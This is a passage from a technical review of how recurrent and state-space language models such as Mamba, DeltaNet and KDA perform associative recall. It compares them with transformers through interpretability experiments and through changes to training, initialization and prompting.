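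Every replacement restored an original Llama layer, so a better fit with the rest of the model cannot alone explain the gain at layer 17. But the experiment does not show that Mamba-2 cannot aggregate. The released Llamba-8B, whose layers were also trained together, scores about 61% on MMLU. Recurrent layers fail to learn aggregation when they only imitate one layer at a time, and further training recovers most of it.

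### Do circuits from small models carry over?

Arora, Rathi and colleagues reported that small transformers bind a key to its value in one layer and retrieve it in the next, while small Mamba models do both in a single layer. Bick and colleagues reply that pretrained models of both kinds develop the same two-stage mechanism. They attribute the contradiction to the earlier experiments' use of artificial tasks and models with at most three layers.

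This reply is only partly convincing. When Arora, Rathi and colleagues looked inside the Mamba layer, they too found two stages, which the method of Bick and colleagues would miss because it searches for pairs of critical layers. The length of what the model must retrieve also matters more than whether the task is artificial or natural. A key and its value are two neighbouring tokens, which fit inside Mamba's short convolution. An exam answer can be much longer, so the recurrence has to collect it and a later layer has to look it up. The small-model experiments had already suggested that Mamba can use either one layer or two, because a Mamba without its convolution learned a two-layer mechanism on the tree task.

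The evidence that recurrent models independently arrive at the same solution as transformers is also limited, because it comes from only one of the study's three models, Falcon-Mamba. Llamba's developers distilled it from Llama-3.1-8B, training it to reproduce the transformer's internal and final outputs. As expected, its gather and aggregate heads are in the same layers as Llama's, 16 and 17. Falcon-Mamba was not distilled. Its critical layers are 35 and 36 of 64, and its selected heads recovered the smallest share of the full score in the study.

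A better test of whether the small-model circuit carries over is to give a pretrained Mamba the same kind of task. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, did this with a Mamba of 130 million parameters, using sequences in which a token A precedes B and later appears again. They used path patching, a form of interchange intervention that lets a replaced activation influence the output only along chosen routes. The search had three steps:

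1. They replaced the recurrent state just before the second A with the state from a sequence that had a different token in place of B. Doing this in layer 17 of 24 lowered the score of B most. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and the other layers hardly mattered.
2. Within layer 17, they replaced the output of the short convolution at one position at a time. Only the position just after B had a large effect.
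3. At that position, they replaced the inputs that the convolution receives from A and from B. Either replacement lowered the score of B considerably.

The convolution therefore combines A and B one token late, and the layer writes the pair into its state at that position. Arora, Rathi and colleagues later found the same delay in nine of ten small Mamba models. For pairs of neighbouring tokens, the small-model circuit does carry over, including the delay, which neither study can explain. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm. Their evidence supports this, although the transformer circuit differs in needing a previous-token head in an earlier layer. They examined only one Mamba model and compared the circuits by inspection, without a numerical measure of similarity.

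They saw the same delay in preliminary work on a harder task, in which the model reads about several people and must name the one who receives something. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) maps the connections between layers that matter for this task. Nearly every earlier layer passes information about the names to layer 39, which feeds the later layers and the output. As in the induction result, one layer plays a central role, but a map of connections does not show what that layer computes.

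Wang, Ge and colleagues also compared how the two kinds of model represent text, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are each active on only a few inputs. For each feature of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text, they searched for the Mamba feature with the most similar activity. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for a second Pythia trained from a different random start, so changing the architecture made little further difference. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single kind of token. Such features could arise from the training text alone, so they are much weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than the patching results.

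### Disabling serial recall

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated patterns in more and larger models. Each prompt repeated one token up to 40 times, with random tokens in between, and ended with that same token. All seven models gave extra probability to tokens that had followed the repeated token earlier. Some models favoured early occurrences and others late ones, but this preference did not distinguish transformers from recurrent models.

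A harder version contained five short episodes, each with a unique cue, a shared token and a unique target. The prompt ended with one cue and the shared token. A model had to use both to choose the right target, because the shared token came before all five targets. The four transformers usually gave the correct target the highest probability. Mamba-130M and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, particularly for the last episode, which is surprising because a fading memory should preserve recent material best.

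Bajaj and colleagues then disabled attention heads that score high on a standard test for induction heads. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this reduced the extra probability more than disabling random heads did. In Llama, disabling the top 100 heads lowered the average probability of the earlier followers by 0.00022, while disabling 100 random heads left it almost unchanged. The probabilities are small because many tokens had followed the repeated one and competed as continuations.

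For the recurrent models, they used gradients to estimate how much each channel contributed to predicting the earlier followers, and selected channels by that estimate. The table gives the share of the recall signal lost when they removed these channels or the same number of random ones. Negative values mean the signal grew.

| Model | 1%, selected | 1%, random | 5%, selected | 5%, random | 10%, selected | 10%, random |
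|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 68% | −92% | 98% | 6% | 94% | 58% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 11% | 36% | 93% | 11% | 90% | 39% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | −17% | 10% | 68% | 43% | 97% | 59% |

Removing 1% of channels gives erratic results, and removing 10% does heavy damage even when the channels are picked at random. The 5% results are the most informative, and in both Mamba models they show that a small set of channels carries most of the signal. This is weaker evidence than the head ablations, because induction heads are scored by where they attend, whereas the channels were chosen for their effect on the same probability that the test measures. The result does not show whether the channels bind tokens, retrieve them or only pass the answer on, and Bajaj and colleagues explicitly do not equate them with induction heads. RecurrentGemma is also a doubtful example of a recurrent model,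 because it contains attention layers.

### Where hybrids retrieve

Those attention layers are essential for retrieval. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) disabled attention in two sizes of RecurrentGemma and in a Jamba model, and retrieval accuracy fell to 0%. Better prompts did not help. When they kept only 15% of the attention heads, retrieval stayed nearly perfect and the models retained 84% of their MMLU performance.

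Bick and colleagues obtained a similar result with a more selective intervention in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. In nine attention heads, they blocked only what the last token of the prompt could read, which stops aggregation but leaves gathering intact. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the score on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%.

These experiments show what each type of layer does in a trained hybrid, but not what the recurrent layers could have learned without attention. Training puts little pressure on a layer to learn retrieval if another part of the network already does it well. Windowed hybrids do worse on long inputs than the same recurrent layers trained alone, which suggests that this happens.

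If a few heads do most of the retrieval, a hybrid should not need whole layers of attention. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, tested this on Llama-3.2-1B. They ranked its 512 attention heads by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the word-list task. They kept the highest-ranked heads, replaced the rest with recurrent ones, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original model.

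| Attention heads kept | Word-list task | SWDE (facts from web pages) | Share of the original's average on five retrieval-heavy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 27.7% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 66.0% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 72.5% | 95.8% |
| 512 | 99.4% | 75.3% | 98.2% |

Ten heads, or 2% of the total, recovered almost everything. Which heads were kept mattered more than how many, since hybrids that kept four whole layers (128 heads) ranged from 89% to 98% depending on the layers. A similar experiment with Qwen2-1.5B gave almost the same results.

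The recurrent heads also contributed to retrieval. In the version with 20 attention heads, 11 attention heads and 5 of the 492 recurrent heads were critical for the word-list task. Shrinking the recurrent state to an eighth of its size lowered the share of retrieval performance from 95.8% to 90.0%. This loss is larger than the gain from doubling the attention heads from 10 to 20, though Bick and colleagues call it limited. They tested only models below 3 billion parameters, and tasks that combine information from several places may need other heads.

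### Vectors that carry a task

Copying and lookup do not explain how a model infers the task in a few-shot prompt. For example, the answer to "sea: mer, bread: pain, milk:" does not appear in the prompt, so the model has to infer that the task is translation. In transformers, some attention heads produce a *function vector*, an activation that represents the inferred task. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform that task.

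Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for such vectors in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each task, they averaged each head's output at the last token of many few-shot prompts. They inserted this average into prompts whose questions and answers had been shuffled, and ranked the heads by how much it raised the score of the correct answer. They then tested the top heads in two ways. They added the vectors to prompts without examples, and they replaced the heads' outputs in few-shot prompts with an average over all tasks, which removes task-specific information.

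On tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, adding the vectors improved the transformers and Mamba considerably. In two hybrids, Zamba2 and Hymba, most of the effect came from the attention heads, although Hymba also needed its Mamba heads for the full improvement. Adding the vectors had little effect on Mamba-2, but replacing the outputs of its top heads hurt it about as much as it hurt the other models. Wang, Tse and Zhu infer that Mamba-2 uses those heads for something other than representing the task, and speculate that each head may be too small to do so.

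The contrast between Mamba and Mamba-2 may partly come from the method. Mamba has no separate heads in this sense, so Wang, Tse and Zhu counted each of its layers as one head. Adding a vector to one "head" therefore changes a whole layer's output in Mamba but only a small part of it in Mamba-2. If Mamba-2 spreads its representation of a task over many heads, scoring heads one at a time could easily miss it. The models also had different training data, which they could not control.

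Function vectors mattered much less on tasks that require understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech, and the two kinds of task mostly involved different heads. On these passage tasks, Mamba-2 and Zamba2 gained almost nothing from correctly labelled examples. But when Wang, Tse and Zhu consistently swapped the labels, so that "hate" became "non-hate", every model learned the new rule to some extent. Mamba-2 can therefore learn an unfamiliar mapping from its prompt without a detectable function vector. Most of the much smaller models that Lee and colleagues trained on children's stories failed a similar test.

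### Relevance that reaches the gates too late

Mamba-2 made mistakes in the phonebook test even when the prompt named the person before the list, and limited memory cannot explain those mistakes. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) investigates the cause in the model Waleffe and colleagues had tested and in Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model with 7.3 billion parameters.

Their first experiment added only a flag, the word "target", in front of the correct entry. On long phone books, the flag more than doubled the first model's accuracy, although accuracy still fell as the list grew. The model could evidently store and return a number, but it had trouble recognising which one to store when the only clue was a name hundreds of tokens earlier.

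To find out whether the number was missing from the state or just hard to read out, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that recover information from activations. For this test, each entry listed one of 20 professions instead of a number. With the flag, the probes recovered the right profession more accurately and from the state in earlier layers. The selection gates also separated the target's digits from other digits more clearly with the flag.

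A gate could reflect the model's success without causing it, so Yarden and colleagues intervened on the gates. They ran the model on each phone book with and without the flag and recorded the gates at the ten digit tokens of the target number. Copying the gate values from the flagged run into the unflagged run raised accuracy almost to the flagged level, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unflagged level.

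They then multiplied the same gates by a constant, without using the flag. Large factors made the model's accuracy almost perfect, and small ones brought it close to zero. This is not a practical fix because it requires knowing in advance where the answer is. A strong enough boost might also make the model return whichever number receives it. Still, the result shows that the rest of the model can keep and read out a number that the gates have written strongly.

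The gates fail to pick out the target because each layer's gates depend only on the current token's representation in that layer. They cannot respond to a token's relevance until earlier layers have added that information. Yarden and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the target's last digit from the last digits of other entries. With the flag, the probes could do this within one or two layers. Without it, they needed almost ten layers to reach their full accuracy, and the gates' own signal took roughly another ten layers to build up.

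By then it is partly too late, because when Yarden and colleagues copied the flagged gate values into the first layer, then the first two, and so on, most of the improvement came from the early and middle layers. In some of these layers, the representation already identified the target, but the gates did not yet respond to it. Copying the whole representation instead of only the gates gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the main weak point is the gates rather than the other quantities the layer computes from the token.

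*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. In Mamba-130M, they amplified activations in one layer that they considered sensitive to the selection gate, which raised accuracy on a needle test from 84% to 92%. The same procedure improved seven state-space models by an average of 8.27% across six benchmarks. But in Mamba-130M it selected 668 of 768 candidate directions, so the intervention amplified most of the layer and cannot isolate the gate's role.

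Yarden and colleagues tested two models, both with Mamba-2 layers, on an artificial phone-book task. Their tests don't establish whether the delay comes from the design, which computes each gate from a single token's representation, or from training on text where retaining a distant question seldom improves prediction. An earlier result points at least partly to training. Small Mamba models that Jelassi and colleagues trained directly on a query-first task solved it perfectly, although the strings had at most 30 tokens.

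## Experiments that change the training and leave the architecture alone

Mamba-2's mistakes on the phone-book task came from gates that responded too late, not from a lack of memory. Several experiments test whether poor recall in general comes from too little memory or from training that does not teach a model to use the memory it has. They change only the training and keep the architecture and state size fixed. If recall improves, a lack of memory cannot have caused the original failure.

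### The gap on ordinary text

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained five language models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text, in contexts of 4,096 tokens. The models shared a common design apart from the layer that mixes tokens. As in *Zoology*, they measured loss separately on tokens that complete a repeated rare pair, which here made up 1.7% of the text. The table shows how much higher each recurrent model's loss was than that of softmax attention, in nats:

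| Tokens | Gated Linear Attention | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rare pairs | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Of these, under 512 tokens back | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Of these, 512 or more tokens back | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All other tokens | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The recurrent models fell furthest behind softmax attention when a rare token returned after 512 or more tokens and the same token preceded it both times, which is the situation that suits an induction head. Their loss was then 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than softmax attention's, compared with at most 0.20 nats higher when a different token preceded the rare one on its return.

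Question-answering scores can hide this weakness. Softmax attention and KDA had seemed equally good partly because neither was retrieving much. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in TriviaQA documents with random words, so that a model could give the new answer only by reading the document. When asked the original question, softmax attention gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and KDA 14.4%. When the prompt ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the figures were 73.8% and 60.3%.

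### What one layer can hold

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers directly on MQAR to measure capacity. With a vocabulary of 8,192, a state of S numbers could hold about S/32 key-value pairs. Changing the number of parameters while keeping S fixed made little difference. This matches the scaling that Koren and colleagues derived for Mamba.

With a vocabulary of about 32,000, the ratio was S/36. Each layer of the language models has 131,072 numbers in its state, so it should hold about 3,600 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this prediction with 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens. A single DeltaNet layer retrieved 3,442 of them, and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018.

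Most layers copied random tokens about equally well, but KDA did much worse. With 4,096 tokens to copy, linear attention got 91% right, DeltaNet 90%, Gated DeltaNet 88% and KDA only 48%, although all four had states of the same size. KDA has a separate forget factor for each channel, and after training, 44% of its channels lost half their content within one token. Gated DeltaNet, with one factor per head, had learned to forget almost nothing. The comparison uses one training run per architecture, but it shows that a layer can waste much of its memory. KDA had the smallest loss gap of the recurrent models on ordinary text, so the best layer for language modelling is not necessarily the easiest to train for copying.

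### Copying before and after fine-tuning

Lindqvist and Orvieto then tested whether pretrained models had learned to copy. They gave DeltaNet and the softmax model the same passage twice in a row and measured how often each model correctly predicted the next token in the second copy. The models received the correct preceding tokens at every step, so they could predict about half of the tokens from the preceding words without copying from the first passage.

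When a passage of 2,048 tokens was repeated, softmax attention correctly predicted 95% of the tokens in the copy and DeltaNet 56%. With passages of 4,096 tokens, the first occurrence barely improved DeltaNet's predictions of the second. Softmax attention's accuracy also fell, to 33%, because the passage and its copy together exceeded the length it had trained on.

Fine-tuning on copying raised DeltaNet's accuracy to 99.8% at 4,096 tokens without a larger state. Softmax attention reached 100% up to that length but fell to 3% at 8,192, while DeltaNet declined gradually, to 62% at 16,384. But the fine-tuning badly damaged DeltaNet as a language model. Its next-token accuracy on passages with no earlier copy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. DeltaNet can therefore learn to copy, but a useful model would have to do so without losing so much of its language modeling ability.

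### Rewarding recall during pretraining

Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two milder changes. The first, sentence repetition, copies passages averaging 64 tokens to a later sentence boundary in the same context. When copied text made up about 10% of the data, the share of tokens that complete a repeated rare pair rose from 1.7% to 2.9%.

The second change gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts better with a long context. For each token, the model computes one probability with the full context and another with a window of at most 512 tokens. The difference between their logarithms is

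Δ = log p_full − log p_short,

and the token's weight in the training loss is

w = min(e^Δ, 5) if Δ > 1, and w = 1 otherwise.

If the longer context raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.3, the token gets a weight of 3. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 doesn't pass the threshold, so the weight stays at 1. Tokens near the start of a short window also keep a weight of 1, because the short-context estimate is unreliable there. The threshold excludes the many tokens that benefit slightly from more context but don't require recall. Without the threshold, recall improved about as much, but the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.087 nats instead of 0.033.

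The reweighting can only strengthen a skill the model has begun to learn, because a distant cue the model cannot yet use produces no difference between the two probabilities, so it gets no extra weight. Sentence repetition avoids this problem by adding new opportunities to copy.

Most runs used these methods only for the last 20% of training. The table shows results for KDA and softmax attention. The document extraction score is the average of FDA and SWDE, the question answering score is the average of four tests, and perplexity is the average over two text collections.

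| Model and training | Document extraction | Question answering | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, standard | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
| KDA, sentence repetition | 31.1% | 30.7% | 28.2 |
| KDA, reweighted loss | 29.5% | 35.2% | 29.2 |
| KDA, both | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
| KDA, both from the start | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |
| Softmax attention, standard | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
| Softmax attention, both | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |

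Across the four recurrent models, the combination raised extraction by 18.5 points and question answering by 5.2, but also raised perplexity by 2.0. Softmax attention's perplexity rose by about the same amount, so the increase seems to come from the changed objective rather than from overcrowding in a fixed-size state. Using both methods from the start improved KDA's recall further without increasing perplexity any more. Sentence repetition behaved the same way in models with 60 million parameters. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences in the table mean little.

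### Finding a planted fact

The gains were much less even on needle tests. One test hides a number in about 4,000 tokens of ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto asked for it with the standard prompt and again with a colon added at the end. These are the accuracies before and after training with sentence repetition:

| Model | Standard prompt | With a colon |
|---|---|---|
| KDA | 55% → 58% | 93% → 99% |
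| Gated DeltaNet | 48% → 21% | 72% → 85% |
| DeltaNet | 24% → 11% | 72% → 98% |
| Gated Linear Attention | 30% → 7% | 66% → 85% |

Three of the four models got worse with the standard prompt, but all four improved with a colon. Most plausibly, the models became better at retrieving the number but less likely to start their answer with it. The reweighted loss had a similar effect on KDA, whose accuracy fell from 55% to 5% with the standard prompt but only from 93% to 91% with the colon.

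Prompt format does not explain every failure. Combining the two methods lowered Gated DeltaNet's accuracy from 72% to 4% even with the colon. With the standard prompt, KDA trained with both methods from the start found the number 99% of the time at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. When Lindqvist and Orvieto supplied the correct earlier tokens of the answer, KDA predicted at least 95% of the answer's tokens at all three lengths. Better recall of single tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that a model produces a complete answer.

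### The interference wall

Small models can fail at recall even when they have to remember very little. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee gave two-layer models four key-value pairs, a stretch of distractors and then one of the keys. A single layer of their best recurrent design could recall 98% of 32 pairs, but in this task all three recurrent designs did no better than chance (1.9%) at sequence lengths of 64, 128 and 256 tokens. Softmax attention was perfect in all 15 runs.

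Boesch and Wee call this failure an interference wall. Four pairs are far below the state's capacity, and gradual forgetting should have done less harm in short sequences than in long ones. Boesch and Wee suggest instead that distractors overwrite the pairs because the model gets only one training signal per sequence, at the end, which is too little to train the gates to ignore distractors.

To test this, they varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, from zero to the full length. A Gated DeltaNet that had scored 2.1% now reached 100% at the full distance. This model reads the sequence in both directions, but a version that reads only from left to right could also learn the task.

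Even with varied distances, only seven of ten runs exceeded 80% accuracy. When Boesch and Wee kept the distance fixed and trained on four answers per sequence, one of ten did. More frequent feedback therefore helped less than varying the distance, which suggests that a sparse training signal was not the only cause of the problem. They did not examine the state directly, so the overwriting remains a hypothesis.

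Longer sequences needed a more careful curriculum. In a harder version of the task, the distractors reused the original keys with new values, and the model had to return the first value. At 256 tokens, training with random distances failed in all nine runs, but gradually increasing the distance worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, increasing the distance on a fixed schedule failed in all six runs. Increasing it only while the model's accuracy stayed above 60% worked in all six, so the apparent limit at 512 tokens came from the schedule.

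These models were tiny, but Boesch and Wee also tested language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters that they had converted from transformers. A similar curriculum raised the larger model's average recall from zero to 90%. However, every converted model that succeeded fell to chance when tested on tokens outside the range used in its recall training, because it had learned to recall particular symbols rather than to bind arbitrary ones.

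### Different pretraining tasks

In *Birdie*, Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024) changed the pretraining task. They argue that next-token prediction does little to teach a recurrent model retrieval, because nearby tokens are usually enough to predict the next one and developers often remove repeated text from the training data. They added tasks such as copying a passage, finding the text between two given phrases, restoring shuffled text and filling in gaps. A small network predicts which tasks will help most and adjusts the mix of tasks during training.

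The Birdie experiments tested 1.4-billion-parameter models on looking up numbers in phone books with 750 to 800 entries, after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on the task. Hawk, a recurrent model, still did poorly after ordinary pretraining, even when it had to find only one number. After pretraining with Birdie, it found single numbers perfectly, although its accuracy declined as the number of requested entries rose to 32. Waleffe and colleagues had expected fine-tuning to help with phone books, but for Hawk it was not enough without the change in pretraining.

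Birdie's full method also changes the architecture by letting half of the layers read the prompt in both directions, so only some of its gains come from training. Two-way reading made little difference for phone books but helped a lot with questions about Wikipedia passages. On those questions, Hawk's answers contained the correct phrase 16.6% of the time after ordinary pretraining, 27.2% with the new tasks alone and 55.8% with two-way reading as well. About a quarter of the improvement came from the training tasks. The tasks had almost no effect on Hawk's general ability, since its average on 21 standard tests was 39.0% with them and 39.1% without.

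Blouir and colleagues also tried a second stage of pretraining, without success, while Lindqvist and Orvieto got large gains by changing only the last fifth of training. The two studies' methods and models differ too much for us to tell why the results differ, but the discrepancy suggests that ordinary training does not always prepare a model to learn recall later.

### Reading the prompt twice

Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, improved recall without any training by repeating the document and the question before asking for the answer. On the second reading, the model has already processed the question, so the question can affect what it stores. They proved a related result for checking whether two lists share an item. A recurrent model that reads the lists once must store the whole first list. If it reads both lists twice, it needs memory proportional only to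 the length of the shorter one, regardless of their order.

Repeating the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 11.0 points across 16 pretrained recurrent models and six recall tests. The models therefore had more usable memory than their accuracy with the standard prompt suggested. However, transformers benefited almost as much. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same 50 billion tokens, Mamba rose from 34.7% to 46.5% and the transformer from 47.8% to 57.8%. A transformer does not have to select what to store, so better use of limited memory cannot explain its gain. It may benefit because it can use the question from the first copy while processing the second. Some of the recurrent models' improvement probably has the same cause.

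### Starting Mamba close to attention

A network's initial weights can also make recall easier or harder to learn. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, noticed that Mamba layers that failed to copy looked only at recent tokens. They therefore set the initial weights so that each layer started out close to linear attention:

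1. They made the decay so weak that the state kept almost everything.
2. They made the weights that produce the keys and queries (B and C) similar to each other, so that matching tokens would respond to one another.
3. In Mamba-2, they also set the short convolution to pass each token through unchanged.

Training could still change all these weights. For the original Mamba, almost all the benefit came from the weak decay. This agrees with the later finding by Tong and colleagues that strong initial decay delays retrieval. Mamba-2 did best with all three changes.

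With this initialization, a four-layer Mamba learned to copy within a few hundred steps. A Mamba-2 with a state dimension of 32 performed about as well as one with a state dimension of 512 and the standard initialization, so the standard initialization had left most of the state's capacity unused. A two-layer Mamba-2 could learn to copy strings of about 4,000 tokens, while the same model with the standard initialization struggled with 1,000. On MQAR, the longest sequences it could learn grew from about 900 to 1,800 tokens.

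Trockman and colleagues found similar weights in some layers of pretrained Mamba models. Initializing every layer of a new model with the weights from one such layer made copying much easier to learn. Training on ordinary text can therefore move a recurrent model toward a structure that supports recall, though apparently only in a few layers.

The new start did not enable models to copy strings much longer than those in training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes such failures to states that the model never encountered during training. After 100 more training steps starting from more varied states, Mamba-2 models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens could process sequences of 32,000 without the usual rise in perplexity. However, perplexity measures general prediction, and a model can keep it low without recalling anything from far back.

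### Capacity and equal training

The results rule out a lack of memory as the main cause of poor recall at the sizes and lengths tested. The strongest evidence is the comparison of DeltaNet's copying before and after fine-tuning.

The counting argument still applies to longer contexts. At about 3,600 pairs per layer, the 20-layer models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained could hold at most about 73,000 pairs, even if no two layers stored the same pair. A text of a million tokens can contain several times as many. Their DeltaNet model, trained to copy passages of up to 16,384 tokens, reached 98% at that length but 77% at 32,768. No training passage was that long, so the decline may reflect unfamiliar length as well as limited memory.

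Architecture still matters even when a change in training succeeds. When both were trained on the same ordinary text, softmax attention learned to copy and DeltaNet did not. Softmax attention also solved the distractor task without the varied distances that recurrent models needed. Ordinary training is insufficient for recurrent models partly because their architecture makes recall harder to learn.

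After both of Lindqvist and Orvieto's training changes, all four recurrent models had a lower loss on distant rare pairs than the standard softmax model, but the changes improved the softmax model too. Compared with a softmax model trained in the same way, which is the clearest comparison, the recurrent models' deficit on these pairs had shrunk by only about 30% to 40%, and KDA's deficit on document extraction had fallen from 31 points to 26. KDA improved by another 10 points when it received the new training from the start, but no softmax model received the same training, so it is unclear whether longer exposure narrows the gap or helps both architectures equally.
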